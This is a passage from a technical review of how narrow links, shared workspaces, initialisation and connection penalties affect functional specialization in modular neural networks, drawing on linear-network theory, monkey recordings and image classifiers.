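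By this account, making equal digits more common should do limited damage as long as every pair of digits still occurs. The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Dorrell and colleagues calculated how much information a unit carries about one variable when the other is known, which excludes the overlap that a digit probe would count. Their result also depends on the limits on activity and energy, since without them the units mixed the two answers even when the answers were independent. The tanh units in the two-module network can be negative, so the theory doesn't apply to them directly.

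Using different kinds of input had the opposite effect to correlation. Separation was stronger when Béna and Goodman used handwritten letters and drew each module's letters from a different set. They suggest this is because learning to recognize one set helps less with the other, and because recognizing both takes more capacity. They expect the same effect in a network that combines sound and vision. But they compared the letters with digits drawn from a single set, so both the type of character and the number of sets changed. Testing both modules on letters from one set would show how much of the gain came from the difference between the inputs and how much from letters being harder to recognize.

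### Why a divided network can still fail to specialize

In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what a module has to be shielded from. They analysed linear networks, which can compute only weighted sums of their inputs. With a hidden layer, such a network still learns in distinct stages, and an equation can describe its whole course of training.

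In their datasets, each object has n yes-or-no features, such as large or small, square or round, and red or blue, coded as +1 or −1. Every combination occurs once, so there are 2ⁿ objects. Each object also has an identity code, an input that equals r for that object and 0 for every other. The input contains k copies of this code, and the output consists of m of the features and q copies of the code.

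A rule based on features carries over to new objects, but one based on identity codes doesn't, because a new object's code was always 0 during training. With three features there are eight objects, and three sufficiently different ones are enough to learn any rule based on the features alone. Three objects chosen at random are enough 57% of the time, four 91% of the time, and five always. A network that relies on the identity code has to see all eight. In this theory, a module specializes if it learns the feature rule without using the identity code.

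During training, the network learns several patterns that connect inputs with outputs. If it starts from small random weights and learns in small steps, the strength a of each pattern at time t is

a(t) = (λ/δ) / (1 − (1 − λ/(δ a₀)) × e^(−2λt/τ))

Here λ measures how strongly the pattern connects inputs with outputs in the data, δ measures how much the inputs vary along the pattern, a₀ is the initial strength, and τ sets the time scale. The strength stays low for a while, then climbs steeply and levels off at λ/δ. It climbs sooner for patterns with a larger λ.

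Only three different values of λ occur:

λ₁ = √((kr² + 2ⁿ)(qr² + 2ⁿ)) / 2ⁿ

λ₂ = √((kr² + 2ⁿ) qr²) / 2ⁿ

λ₃ = √(kq) r² / 2ⁿ

For example, suppose there are three features and the network has to report each object's colour and identity. With one copy of the identity code on each side and r = 1, the three values are 9/8 for colour, 3/8 for size and shape, and 1/8 for whatever the features leave out. The colour pattern and the last pattern both level off at a strength of 1, so if they start equally weak, the last takes nine times as long to level off.

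The network therefore learns colour first, but the first pattern combines the colour feature with the identity codes of all the objects of each colour. When training ends, the colour feature has a weight of 8/9 towards the colour output, and each identity input has a weight of 1/9 or −1/9, depending on the object's colour. For a red object, the two contributions add up to 8/9 + 1/9 = 1. A weight of 1 on the colour feature alone would give the same output, but using both inputs keeps the weights smaller overall, and training from small weights leads to that solution.

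Jarvis and colleagues compared three architectures. Applying their equations to this case gives the following weights towards the colour output.

| Architecture | Weight on the colour feature | Size of the weight on each identity input |
|---|---|---|
| One undivided network | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| One module per output, both seeing all inputs | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| One module per output, each seeing only its own inputs | 1 | 0 |

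If each output has its own module, the colour module can learn before the identity module has finished, but the final weights are the same as in the undivided network. The colour module specializes only if it has no access to the identity code. The outputs must also be fully divided, because a colour module that also has to output even one copy of the identity code behaves much like the undivided network. Jarvis and colleagues tried four other learning rules in the undivided network, and these changed how fast it learned but not the patterns it learned.

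Their more realistic example is a module meant to recognize red. If many of its training images show a Ferrari logo, it will learn to use the logo, even though the colour alone would have been enough.

They also tested the idea on a nonlinear image classifier. Each image showed three handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to name each digit separately and also classify the whole number as one of 1,000 labels, from 0 to 999. One version used the same layers for both tasks. The other had two parallel sets of layers, each half as large, one for each task. On new images, the parallel version named the separate digits almost without error, while the shared version did far worse. Neither could reliably name the whole numbers in these images.

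Dividing only the outputs helped here, even though both sets of layers received the whole image. This seems to go beyond what the linear theory guarantees. It probably happened because no input in an image is reserved for one particular number, so the layers that classify separate digits had no simple identity code to use as a shortcut.

In a network with a link, messages from the other module can act as the identity code. Training will tend to give some weight to a message that is correlated with a module's digit, even if the module can recognize the digit from its own image alone. Correlation between sub-tasks can therefore cause a real loss of separation as well as a lower score. Jarvis and colleagues didn't model links, and the fractions in the table apply only to linear networks, so the theory doesn't predict how much a tanh module would rely on such a message.

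### How similar modules come to differ

If both modules see the same inputs, the wiring doesn't determine which module takes which sub-task, so small differences between them have to grow during training for them to specialize. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* that whether this happens depends strongly on the initial weights. Weights that are unbalanced or have high entropy (roughly, vary widely) can favour specialized solutions.

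Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* that the size of the training steps also matters. They studied linear networks with several parallel pathways. Earlier theory, which assumed very small steps, predicted that each feature would end up in a single pathway. Kim and Lee found that training with large steps starts the same way, but the weights then begin to oscillate and the features spread across the pathways again. They prove that solutions with one pathway per feature are sharper minima, where a small change in the weights raises the error more steeply, so training with large steps can't settle there.

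Both studies suggest how a sweep of widths could mislead, though neither concerns a narrow link. If the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights changes with the width, we can't tell from the sweep which change affected the separation. Repeating each width from several random starts also matters more when the modules share their inputs.

### Excitatory and inhibitory links

A link can add one module's signal to the other's or subtract it. Jeong (2026), in *Inhibitory Cross-Talk Enables Functional Lateralization in Attention-Coupled Latent Memory*, compared the two in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The inspiration came from the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, whose net effect is thought to be inhibitory. Jeong gave the transformer two memory banks of 16 slots each and updated the left one as follows, with symbols simplified:

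L ← γL + G (V W + s U C)

L is the left bank, γ makes old contents fade, and G depends on how much attention the left bank receives. V and U are signals computed from the left and right banks, and W and C are trained weights. The sign s is +1 for an excitatory link and −1 for an inhibitory one. If there is no link, C stays at zero. The right bank follows the same rule with left and right swapped.

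The left bank's task was to continue a letter sequence in which a fixed random cipher determined each next letter, so the network had to memorize all 26 pairs. The right bank's task was to count up in single digits, with 0 following 9. A third dataset interleaved the two sequences. Separation is +1 when only the left bank is active and −1 when only the right bank is. Misrouted attention is the share of attention that goes to the wrong bank on the interleaved sequences, where 0.5 means no division.

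| Link | Separation on letters | Separation on digits | Misrouted attention | Accuracy on interleaved sequences | Loss on interleaved sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 94.4% | 0.1456 |
| Excitatory | −0.82 | −0.93 | 0.46 | 95.8% | 0.1017 |
| Inhibitory | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.03 | 94.4% | 0.1454 |

With the excitatory link, the right bank took over both tasks and the loss fell by 30%. As in the two-module network, nothing in training favored keeping a division that made the answers worse. The inhibitory link kept the division, but the network performed almost exactly as it did with no link. The letters and digits never depend on each other, so neither bank needed information from the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an inhibitory link can carry necessary information while keeping functions separate.

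In all three conditions, an additional term in the training objective encouraged the division by using task labels to reward attention to the correct bank. The excitatory network still lost its division, but the other two networks may have kept theirs because of this reward.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the inhibitory and excitatory conditions allow exactly the same networks unless something constrains the sign of the weights C. The sign s multiplies C, and training can make these weights positive or negative, so an inhibitory link with weights C is identical to an excitatory link with weights −C. If the initial weights are also as likely to be negative as positive, the two conditions should give the same results on average. The large difference in the table could then be due to chance differences between training runs, and Jeong doesn't report how much the results vary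 from run to run.

Jeong's follow-up from the same month, *A Miniature Brain Transformer* (2026), fits this reading. It kept the two banks, the counting task and the labelled reward, but replaced the cipher with a harder memory task. Each sequence listed 32 pairs of symbols, and the network then had to give the partners of four of the symbols. After 30 passes through the training data, neither the inhibitory nor the excitatory network had divided the work. Both had a separation score of 0.250 and a misrouted share of attention of 0.253.

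Jeong then added components to the inhibitory network one at a time. Two gates that control how strongly the network writes to memory made almost no difference, but the next addition, a context buffer, reduced misrouted attention. The buffer holds a running average of what the network has recently retrieved. This average differs between the two tasks and influences which bank receives attention. On the eleventh pass, misrouted attention fell from 0.250 to 0.029, and it ended at 0.002. Separation rose to 0.501, which isn't comparable with the earlier scores of 1.00 because Jeong measured it on mixed data.

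The follow-up shows that an inhibitory link isn't enough to divide the banks, even when training rewards the division. Jeong concludes that division requires both the buffer, which creates a small difference between the banks, and inhibition, which amplifies it. But the ablation included the buffer only in inhibitory networks, so the buffer might work just as well with an excitatory link or no link.

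There are also reasons to be cautious about the follow-up's results. Accuracy on the memory task was about 5% in every version, so the network learned to direct attention to a bank for a task it couldn't do. The two scores for the undivided banks, 0.250 and 0.253, are also listed for an ordinary transformer with no banks, so they may reflect how the scores were computed more than how the undivided banks behaved.

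A fair test of whether the link's sign matters would fix the signs of its weights during training, as Deep-R does for each connection, and use units whose activity can't be negative. With tanh units, a negative weight on a negative activity still adds to the receiving unit's input, so fixing the weights' signs alone would not make a link inhibitory. The task would also have to require the modules to exchange some information, because otherwise removing the link would protect their functions just as well.

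## Narrow links in chains of areas, shared workspaces and divided image classifiers

Béna and Goodman's two modules work side by side, and each needs one bit from the other. In other networks, the modules form a chain in which each passes its results to the next, or they all communicate through a shared memory. Some image classifiers consist of two halves that connect only at certain layers. Researchers have looked for a division of labour in all three designs, but they have rarely varied the width of the link and measured separation in the same experiment.

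### Colour and direction in the monkey brain

*The information bottleneck as a principle underlying multi-area cortical representations during decision-making* (Kleinman, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a chain of areas in monkeys and in artificial networks. In the checkerboard task, a monkey first sees a red target and a green target, one on the left and one on the right. A checkerboard of 225 red and green squares then appears between them. The monkey has to judge which colour has more squares and reach for the target of that colour. The targets swap sides at random from trial to trial, so the correct direction depends on both the majority colour and the positions of the targets.

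| Colour with more squares | Red target on the left | Red target on the right |
|---|---|---|
| red | reach left | reach right |
| green | reach right | reach left |

Colour, layout and direction are 1 bit each. Any two of them determine the third, but one alone gives no information about either of the others. An area that only has to start the movement can therefore hold the direction (a minimal sufficient representation for this task) and no information about colour. With perfect separation, a probe for colour is right 50% of the time. This makes separation easier to judge than in the parity-choice task, where even the ideal message helps a probe guess the other digit.

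The researchers recorded from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, and the dorsal premotor cortex, which lies further along the path to movement. They trained classifiers to predict each variable from the activity around the start of the reach. They estimated the information in bits as 1 minus the classifier's average loss, using only sessions in which the classifier did significantly better than chance.

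| Variable | Accuracy, prefrontal | Accuracy, premotor | Bits, prefrontal | Bits, premotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 86% | 88% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Target layout | 59% | 52% | 0.07 | 0.013 |
| Colour | 57% | 51% | 0.06 | 0.005 |

The information about colour is about twelve times smaller in the premotor cortex, while the information about direction doesn't differ significantly between the areas. But the premotor cortex may still carry some information about colour. For each session, the researchers shuffled the trials 100 times and counted the real accuracy as significant if it beat the 99th percentile of the shuffled results. About 1% of sessions should pass this test by chance, yet 19% of premotor sessions passed it for colour and 26% for layout. *A mechanistic multi-area recurrent network model of decision-making* (Kleinman, Chandrasekaran and Kao, 2021) had used a different test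 and found no premotor session in which accuracy for colour was significantly above chance.

The absolute numbers also depend on how many cells the electrodes reach. Each session in the decoding analysis covered only 2 to 49 neurons or small groups of neurons, and even in the prefrontal cortex these gave only 0.06 of the 1 bit of information about colour. The recordings are therefore better evidence that the areas differ than that either one lacks information. They also can't show the effect of the link's width, because nobody changed the connections in the monkeys' brains. To study that effect, the researchers used an artificial network.

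### Three areas in a row

The network has three areas of 100 units each. Only area 1 receives the inputs, which are the colours of the two targets and a noisy signal for the balance of red and green. Only area 3 produces the outputs, which are the evidence for reaching left and for reaching right. Neighbouring areas connect in both directions, but areas 1 and 3 have no direct connection, so input information must pass through two links to reach area 3.

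The units also follow Dale's law, a biological rule of thumb that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Each area has 80 excitatory units, whose outgoing weights are never negative, and 20 inhibitory units, whose outgoing weights are never positive. Only the excitatory units send signals to other areas. The main version has about 10% of the possible forward connections and about 5% of the backward ones. The researchers took these figures from a map of the connections between prefrontal and premotor cortex in macaques.

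In 2021, Kleinman and colleagues reported that, after training, a probe could decode the chosen colour with 93% accuracy from area 1, 76% from area 2 and 51% from area 3. For the target layout, the figures were 99%, 87% and 54%. In the later paper, accuracy for direction rose from 94.4% in area 1 to 99.4% in area 3. The probe was a small nonlinear network, so its failure to decode colour from area 3 is fairly good evidence that little information about colour was left there.

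Colour accounted for only about 0.13% of the variation in Area 2's activity, and plots of the activity's main patterns separated by direction but not by colour. A researcher who relied on those plots would have concluded that the colour information was gone, although the probe still identified the colour correctly three times out of four.

Area 1 holds the colour, the layout and the direction, while area 3 holds the direction and almost nothing about the other two. So the difficult part of the task happens in area 1. Area 3 then turns the resulting signal into a choice, using two pools of excitatory units that suppress each other through inhibitory units.

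Hiding the colour from area 3 doesn't lower accuracy either, since area 3 never needs it. In the parity-choice network, by contrast, a narrower link makes it harder to send something the other module needs. Accuracy and separation conflict much less when the modules can be arranged in a chain, so that each one needs only the previous one's result.

### Changing the density of the forward connections

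Kleinman and colleagues then varied the wiring, training eight networks for each setting and probing the last area for colour. They began with three-area networks that did not obey Dale's law. The probe's accuracy fell as the forward connections became sparser, but it stayed significantly above chance even with 1% of them, which is 100 of the 10,000 possible between two areas of 100 units.

In networks that followed Dale's law, the result depended on which units received the forward connections. The researchers first kept 10% of the excitatory-to-excitatory connections and varied the number of excitatory-to-inhibitory ones. Colour information fell to chance level when no more than 2 to 5% of the excitatory-to-inhibitory connections existed (the 2021 paper gives 2% as the limit). When the researchers removed these connections altogether, the last area generally held almost no colour information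 at any density of excitatory-to-excitatory connections from 10% to 100%.

In numbers of connections, the results look like this.

| Dale's law | Forward connections from one area to the next | Colour in the last area |
|---|---|---|
| no | 100 | above chance |
| yes | 640 to excitatory units, at most 32 to 80 to inhibitory units | at chance |
| yes | 640 to 6,400 to excitatory units, none to inhibitory units | close to chance |

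So less colour information got through a link with thousands of connections than through a link with a hundred. This is evidence against the idea that width alone determines separation. Kleinman and colleagues conclude that a connection bottleneck was the key design choice, but their definition of a bottleneck includes having several areas and few connections onto inhibitory units, as well as sparse connections between areas. Their sweep suggests that density matters in networks without Dale's law, where sparser connections reduce colour information without removing it, but hardly matters between excitatory units in networks that obey the law.

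The number of areas also mattered. A single area could do the task, but colour stayed fully readable in it. With two areas, colour took up much less of the activity in the last one, but a probe could still read it. The probe's accuracy fell close to chance only with three or four areas. Raising the share of backward connections from 0 to 5 or 10% made little difference.

The two papers differ slightly on how robust the result is. In 2021, Kleinman and colleagues noted exceptions when the network had relatively few units or a relatively high learning rate. The 2025 paper reports little or no colour information in area 3 at every setting tested.

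Here 100 connections let colour through, whereas Béna and Goodman's 100-unit modules began to separate at roughly that number. One reason could be that colour is a single bit. A message too crude to identify one of ten digits may still distinguish red from green, so a probe for colour is a harder test of separation to pass. The two networks also differ in their units, their inputs and their training.

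### Which patterns the link transmits

The mechanism in these networks helps explain why counting connections isn't enough. Suppose an area has two units that both respond to direction and colour. Let d be +1 for left and −1 for right, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for green. One unit's activity is d + c, and the other's is d − c. The signal that a unit in the next area receives from them depends on the weights of the two connections.

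| Weights on the two connections | Signal received |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2d |
| 1 and 0.8 | 1.8d + 0.2c |
| 1 and −1 | 2c |
| 1 and 0 | d + c |

The first three links have the same width, but one transmits only direction, one mostly direction and one only colour. In the last row, removing a connection makes the link narrower but worsens the separation, and colour arrives as strongly as direction.

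The link in the second row weakens the colour signal without removing it, so noise can obscure what remains. With random noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to the received signal, a probe can still read the direction almost perfectly but gets the colour right only about 66% of the time. Another link of the same kind would weaken the colour signal again. This fits the trained network, where colour was still readable after one link and nearly unreadable after two.

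To find out what the trained links transmitted, Kleinman and colleagues used singular value decomposition to rank the patterns of activity in area 1 by how strongly the link to area 2 passed them on. Area 1 has 80 excitatory units, so there are 80 such patterns. A random pattern would have, on average, 1/80 of its squared length along the strongest of them. The pattern that represented direction had more than half, while the pattern that represented colour had about as much as a random one.

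Training had therefore aligned the link with direction but not with colour, which is mainly why colour was weak in area 2. The 2021 paper had described colour as leaning towards the patterns that the link blocks. The researchers corrected this in the later version after a reviewer pointed out that the data showed only random alignment. The correction matters to a designer because a randomly aligned link still passes some colour information, which a link that blocked colour would remove.

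Two patterns accounted for 97.7% of the variation among area 1's excitatory units, but the two patterns that the link transmitted best captured only 40.0% of it, so the link did not simply pass on the strongest patterns. The connections within area 1 amplified the colour rather than filtering it out.

Alignment can protect separation only if the sending module represents the two kinds of information in different patterns. If direction and colour had used the same pattern, no choice of weights could have favoured direction. The overlap between their patterns was 0.13 in area 1 and 0.18 in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical).

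Colour survived in the networks without Dale's law, which also had much weaker alignment with direction. The example with two units suggests a possible reason. When the weights can't be negative, the receiving unit can add the two signals but can't subtract one from the other, so colour never arrives more strongly than direction. Connections onto inhibitory units would make subtraction possible again, which may be why even a modest number of them let colour through. Kleinman and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also measured alignment only after training, and did not realign a link with colour to see whether colour then appeared in area 3.

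A reviewer of the paper pointed out that low-rank links, instead of sparse ones, could create a bottleneck. The researchers replied that a low-rank link would be a stricter version of what they had observed.

### Whether a principle of compression explains the result

Kleinman and colleagues present their findings as evidence that the cortex follows the information bottleneck principle, keeping what the output needs and discarding the rest. A reviewer of the study's first version, *A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making* (2023), objected that the principle is a general method of compression that describes what a good summary of the input contains, but not which area should hold it. A single step could do all the compression, and since direction was already readable in area 1, the task gave no reason to add further areas.

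In their reply, the researchers agreed that the principle doesn't specify where or how compression happens. They argued that it still predicts that some later area holds only what the output needs, which the recordings could have contradicted. They contrasted this with InfoMax, in which every area keeps as much of the input as it can, perhaps to protect against damage or for use in other tasks. They wrote that the loss of information between these two particular areas was an empirical finding, not a prediction.

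The reviewer was not persuaded, and pointed out in the second round of reviews that the study never uses the principle, because the networks learned by standard methods with no compression term in the training objective. They also found it confusing to treat colour as irrelevant to a decision that depends on it. A second reviewer worried that the model's structure made the result inevitable, since stimulus information enters at area 1 and will naturally fade in later areas. The published reply covers only the first round, so it doesn't answer these points directly. The editors of *eLife*, which published the study, judged many of the conclusions to have solid support but called the evidence for the main interpretation incomplete.

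A chain of areas doesn't make the loss of colour inevitable, at least in the networks. Three-area networks without Dale's law have the same chain, and colour survived in them. Information can't increase along a chain that has no other source of it, but how much is lost depends on the wiring. The objection to the principle itself seems right, because the single-area network solved the task and kept the colour. Success at the task therefore doesn't by itself make a network discard information it no longer needs. A designer can accept the sweep's results without accepting the theory, and should not assume that compression will happen wherever a link is narrow.

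### A workspace that all modules share

Linking every pair of modules takes much more computation as modules are added, because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten modules to 4,950 for a hundred. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) replaces the pairwise links with a small shared memory. The idea comes from global workspace theory in cognitive science, which holds that specialized processes in the mind exchange information through a common channel of limited capacity.

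The workspace consists of a few slots, each a list of numbers. At every step, the modules first compete to write to it. The update, before some gating that lets a slot keep part of its old contents, is

M ← softmax( (M A)(R B)ᵀ / √d ) R C

M holds the slots, one per row, and R holds the current states of the modules. A, B and C are trained weights, and d is the length of the lists being compared. The product inside the brackets scores how well each module's state matches what each slot already contains. The softmax function turns each slot's scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the slot receives a blend of the modules' contributions in those proportions.

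For example, if three modules score 2, 1 and 0 for a slot, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. In this soft competition, even the weakest module contributes. In a harder form, only the k highest-scoring modules may write. With k = 2, the shares become 73%, 27% and 0%.

In the broadcast step that follows, every module compares its own state with every slot and adds a blend of the slots' contents to its state. All modules can read all slots, so a message written for one module is also available to the rest. This is a disadvantage for separation, because each reader's trained weights must filter out what it doesn't need, whereas a direct link exposes information only to the module at the other end.

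The number of slots is also a poor guide to capacity. In one experiment, four modules of 40 numbers each shared two slots of 160 numbers each, so the workspace could hold twice as many numbers as all the modules together. In such a case, blending restricts the exchange, because a module reading the workspace receives a mixture of contributions and may not be able to separate them.

### What happened when the number of slots changed

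Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots in one task, predicting the movement of bouncing balls. They added the workspace to SCOFF, an earlier network whose modules communicate in pairs. They reported both the prediction error and the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings of the same items agree. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. Here it measures how cleanly the network assigns different balls to different places in its internal representation.

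| Communication | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| In pairs, no workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

This experiment varied the width and scored separation at each setting. Separation was worst at the narrowest setting, where Béna and Goodman had found it best. It peaked at five slots, where the error was also lowest. Goyal and colleagues read the decline at ten slots as support for limiting the bandwidth, but separation also rose from two slots to five.

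The two experiments may differ because each module in the parity-choice network can recognize its own digit without help, whereas nothing in the bouncing-ball network fixes in advance which module follows which ball. The bouncing-ball modules may therefore need to exchange information to divide the work. Collisions also make each ball's path depend on the others, so a network with too little communication could fail both to coordinate its modules and to predict the balls' paths.

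There are reasons to be cautious about the optimum of five. Separation fell from 0.891 with eight slots to 0.351 with ten, a drop that seems too abrupt for a 25% increase in capacity alone to explain. Separation and accuracy also rose and fell together, so both could reflect how well training happened to go at each setting. The index scores how the network groups the balls but doesn't measure what each module encodes about balls that belong to other modules. A module could represent one ball cleanly and still encode the positions of all the rest, which a probe would reveal.

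A second experiment examined the division of labour more directly but did not vary the number of slots. The network generated pictures of four handwritten digits in a row, one pixel at a time, and the researchers mapped which of its four modules were active for each pixel. When the modules communicated in pairs, one module was active everywhere. With a workspace of two slots, one module handled the central parts of the digits, another the background between neighbouring digits, and another the background above and below. The test loss was 0.000042 with the workspace, compared with 0.000050 with pairwise communication.

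The modules did specialize, but they did not take one digit each, even though the four digits were chosen independently and would have made natural sub-tasks. The evidence consists of maps from four test images, with no score to compare across networks.

The remaining experiments measured only task performance. In a test of tracking a hidden object through a video, a transformer with a workspace was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary transformer, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Networks with a workspace also learned faster on questions about the relations between shapes. When networks learned one Atari game and then another, the median score with a workspace was 13% higher on the first game and 11% higher on the second. Goyal and colleagues attribute the gain on the games to a better division of knowledge among the modules, but did not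 test this.

Separate functions would be hard to find in the transformers in any case, because each "module" is a position in the input, such as one patch of an image, and all positions share the same weights. The positions can hold different information, but they can't learn different jobs as modules with their own weights can.

### AlexNet and its two halves

AlexNet, the image classifier described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), is one of the best-known cases of specialization in a divided network. It was too large for the memory of one of the researchers' graphics processors, so they split most of its layers across two. Units in the second, fourth and fifth layers received input only from the half on their own processor, while the third layer and the final layers received input from both halves.

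The first layer had 96 filters, small patterns that the network compares with every part of the image, and each processor held 48 of them. After training, the filters on one processor responded to edges and textures, mostly regardless of colour, while those on the other were mostly specific to colour. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that this split appeared in every run, whatever the initial weights, although which processor held which group varied.

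The division probably came from the missing connections between the first and second layers. It can't have come from separate inputs, because both halves received the whole image in full colour. Without those connections, a second-layer unit can combine only the filters in its own half, so a colour filter is more useful if the other colour filters are there too. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) proposed a similar feedback in *Branch Specialization*, in which the early part of a branch learns features that the later part can use and the later part comes to rely on them, so a small initial difference grows.

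Voss and colleagues also found related features grouped in the same branch of InceptionV1, another image classifier, whose layers divide into parallel paths. Those paths use filters of different sizes, so some features may have formed where the filter size suited them. Traces of a similar grouping also appeared in the early weights of networks without branches. This suggests that the grouping partly follows the structure of images, and that branching reveals or sharpens it.

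AlexNet provides limited evidence about width because p between its halves is 0 from the first layer to the second and 1 from the second to the third, with no intermediate values. The visible specialization is in the first layer, before the halves exchange anything. From the third layer on, the half without colour filters can receive colour information from the other. Showing whether the later layers keep separate functions takes a probe or an ablation, because inspecting filters only shows what the first layer responds to.

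The accuracy figures don't isolate the effect of the division either. When only the top answer counted, the two-processor network's error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than a single-processor version's, but that version had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. A fair test would keep the number of filters constant, vary the share of connections that cross between the halves at each layer, and measure how much colour information each half encodes.

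### Large language models

Of these experiments, the closest to a language model is a test by Goyal and colleagues on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words and symbols. They divided the middle layers of a transformer into four modules and compared pairwise communication with a workspace of two slots. The workspace predicted the next word better, and it helped most when only two modules could write to it at a time. But they didn't vary the number of slots in this test, and they measured only how well the network predicted words. The model was also tiny by 2026 standards.

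None of these studies varied the width of a link inside a large language model while measuring how separate the model's parts remained, and it is unclear whether anyone had done so by late 2026. An ordinary language model has no obvious link to narrow, because all its layers read from and add to the same long list of numbers at each position. An experimenter would first have to divide the model into modules, as Goyal and colleagues did, and decide which sub-task each module should keep.

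## Letting training limit the connections or the shared information

A designer who doesn't know how wide a link should be can let training decide. The designer adds a penalty for each connection to the error that training minimizes, so that a connection remains only if it lowers the error by more than the penalty. The penalty can instead apply to the information that two modules share, without limiting the connections themselves. In either case, someone still has to check whether the modules' functions have separated as well as their wiring.

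### A price on every connection

In its most common form, the penalty grows with the size of each weight:

loss = task error + λ × the sum, over all connections, of c × |w|

w is a connection's weight, c is its penalty per unit of weight, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. When c is 1 for every connection, this is the L1 penalty. Like Deep-R, it moves every weight towards zero by a constant amount at each step. Deep-R replaces each connection that disappears, but this method allows the number of connections to fall.

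In the parity-choice network, a penalty of this kind would remove connections that carry only surplus information. But the penalty depends on the size of the weights rather than how much information they carry. If it applied only to the link, one module could send its whole digit through tiny weights, and the other could amplify the weak signal with large weights. Adding noise at the receiving end would help, because the noise would mask weak signals and the penalty would discourage enlarging the link's weights to compensate.

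Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, gave units positions in space and penalized longer connections, which encouraged local groups of units to take on different functions. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small networks to recognize patterns in the two halves of an eight-pixel image. Selecting for performance alone produced non-modular networks, while also penalizing connections produced modular ones, many of which handled the left and right halves in separate modules. The two halves of that task stay independent until the final step, so penalizing connections also favoured separate functions.

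### Giving units a position

In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) placed the units of recurrent networks in a three-dimensional box. Training penalized each connection according to its length and its communicability, a measure of how easily signals pass between two units along all the paths that join them. The trained networks had modular wiring, and units with similar functions sat close together. But the units used a mixed code, in which one unit responds to several of the task's variables, which falls short of having one module per sub-task.

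Brain-inspired modular training, the method in *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023), needed a different extra step, which was swapping units within a layer. The method arranges each layer's units in a row and penalizes every weight in proportion to the length of its connection. In one of the paper's settings, the penalty per unit of weight is 0.1 for a connection straight up to the next layer and 2.1 for one that crosses the full width of the network. Gradient descent reduces the penalty by shrinking weights, but it can't move a useful unit to a better place. Every 200 steps, the method therefore takes the units with the largest total weights and swaps each with whichever unit in its layer lowers the penalty most. Each unit keeps all its connections when it moves, so the network computes exactly what it did before.

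When the sub-tasks were independent, the functions separated completely. A network trained to calculate x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ split into two parallel modules, one for each formula, with no visible link between them. A network trained on a single task, addition modulo 59, still formed three visible modules. Silencing one of these reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues' comparison of the modules to voters in a majority is loose, because two voters who agree still have a majority without the third, whereas any two modules usually failed. Each module seems to supply part of the evidence for the same answer, so the separate wiring did not give the modules separate functions.

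The method also works in recurrent networks. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained 400 units on a 20 × 20 grid to perform 20 short cognitive tasks. Only about 100 units still mattered after training. They grouped the units by the tasks during which their activity varied, then checked whether units in the same group were neighbours on the grid. With the distance penalty and swaps, units in the same group were neighbours far more often than in random rearrangements. With a plain L1 penalty or no penalty, the arrangement was no better than random.

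This comparison is weak evidence on whether the distance penalty made the functions more separate. Without distance in the loss, swapping the positions of two units doesn't change the loss, so training does not push related units together, and even a network with perfectly modular wiring would fail the test. Q leaves out position for the same reason. A better test of whether distance helps would compare how strongly the groups connect to each other in each network. The distance-trained network did keep some fairly strong connections between units far apart on the grid, which Liu and colleagues attribute to communication between modules. These long connections apparently improved task performance enough to offset the distance penalty they added.

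### Sparsity in a network with five tasks

A plain penalty on weights can also divide the work in a network that has no modules or positions. *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, October 2026) is the most thorough test. The networks received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and had to output the last seven binary digits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each network had three hidden layers of 300 units, shared by all five rules, and a separate block of outputs for each rule. Shi, Ouyang and Qian trained 30 networks at each penalty strength.

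To score separation, they estimated how much each rule's output would change if a given weight were zero, and kept the most important quarter of the weights for each rule. They then worked out what share of a weight's importance belonged to each rule and calculated

z = (sum of the squared shares − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight that matters to only one rule scores 1, and a weight that matters equally to all five scores 0. A weight that divides its importance evenly between two rules scores (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.375. The separation score for a layer, M, is the average of z, with more important weights counting for more. These are the median scores for the deepest hidden layer at the end of training:

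| Penalty strength in the loss | Separation score, M |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 |
| 0.2 | 0.481 |
| 1 | 0.883 |
| 2 | 0.874 |

(The study's charts label these strengths 0, 1, 5 and 10.) The middle layer specialized less, and the first layer remained largely shared. Each rule has its own outputs, so some specialization near them is expected. But the networks without a penalty had the same outputs and scored only 0.277, so the penalty made a real difference.

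A penalty on squared weights gave lower scores in the deeper layers than the L1 penalty did, and it left each rule dependent on more weights. The squared penalty pushes a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so it leaves many small weights in place, while the L1 penalty can remove them.

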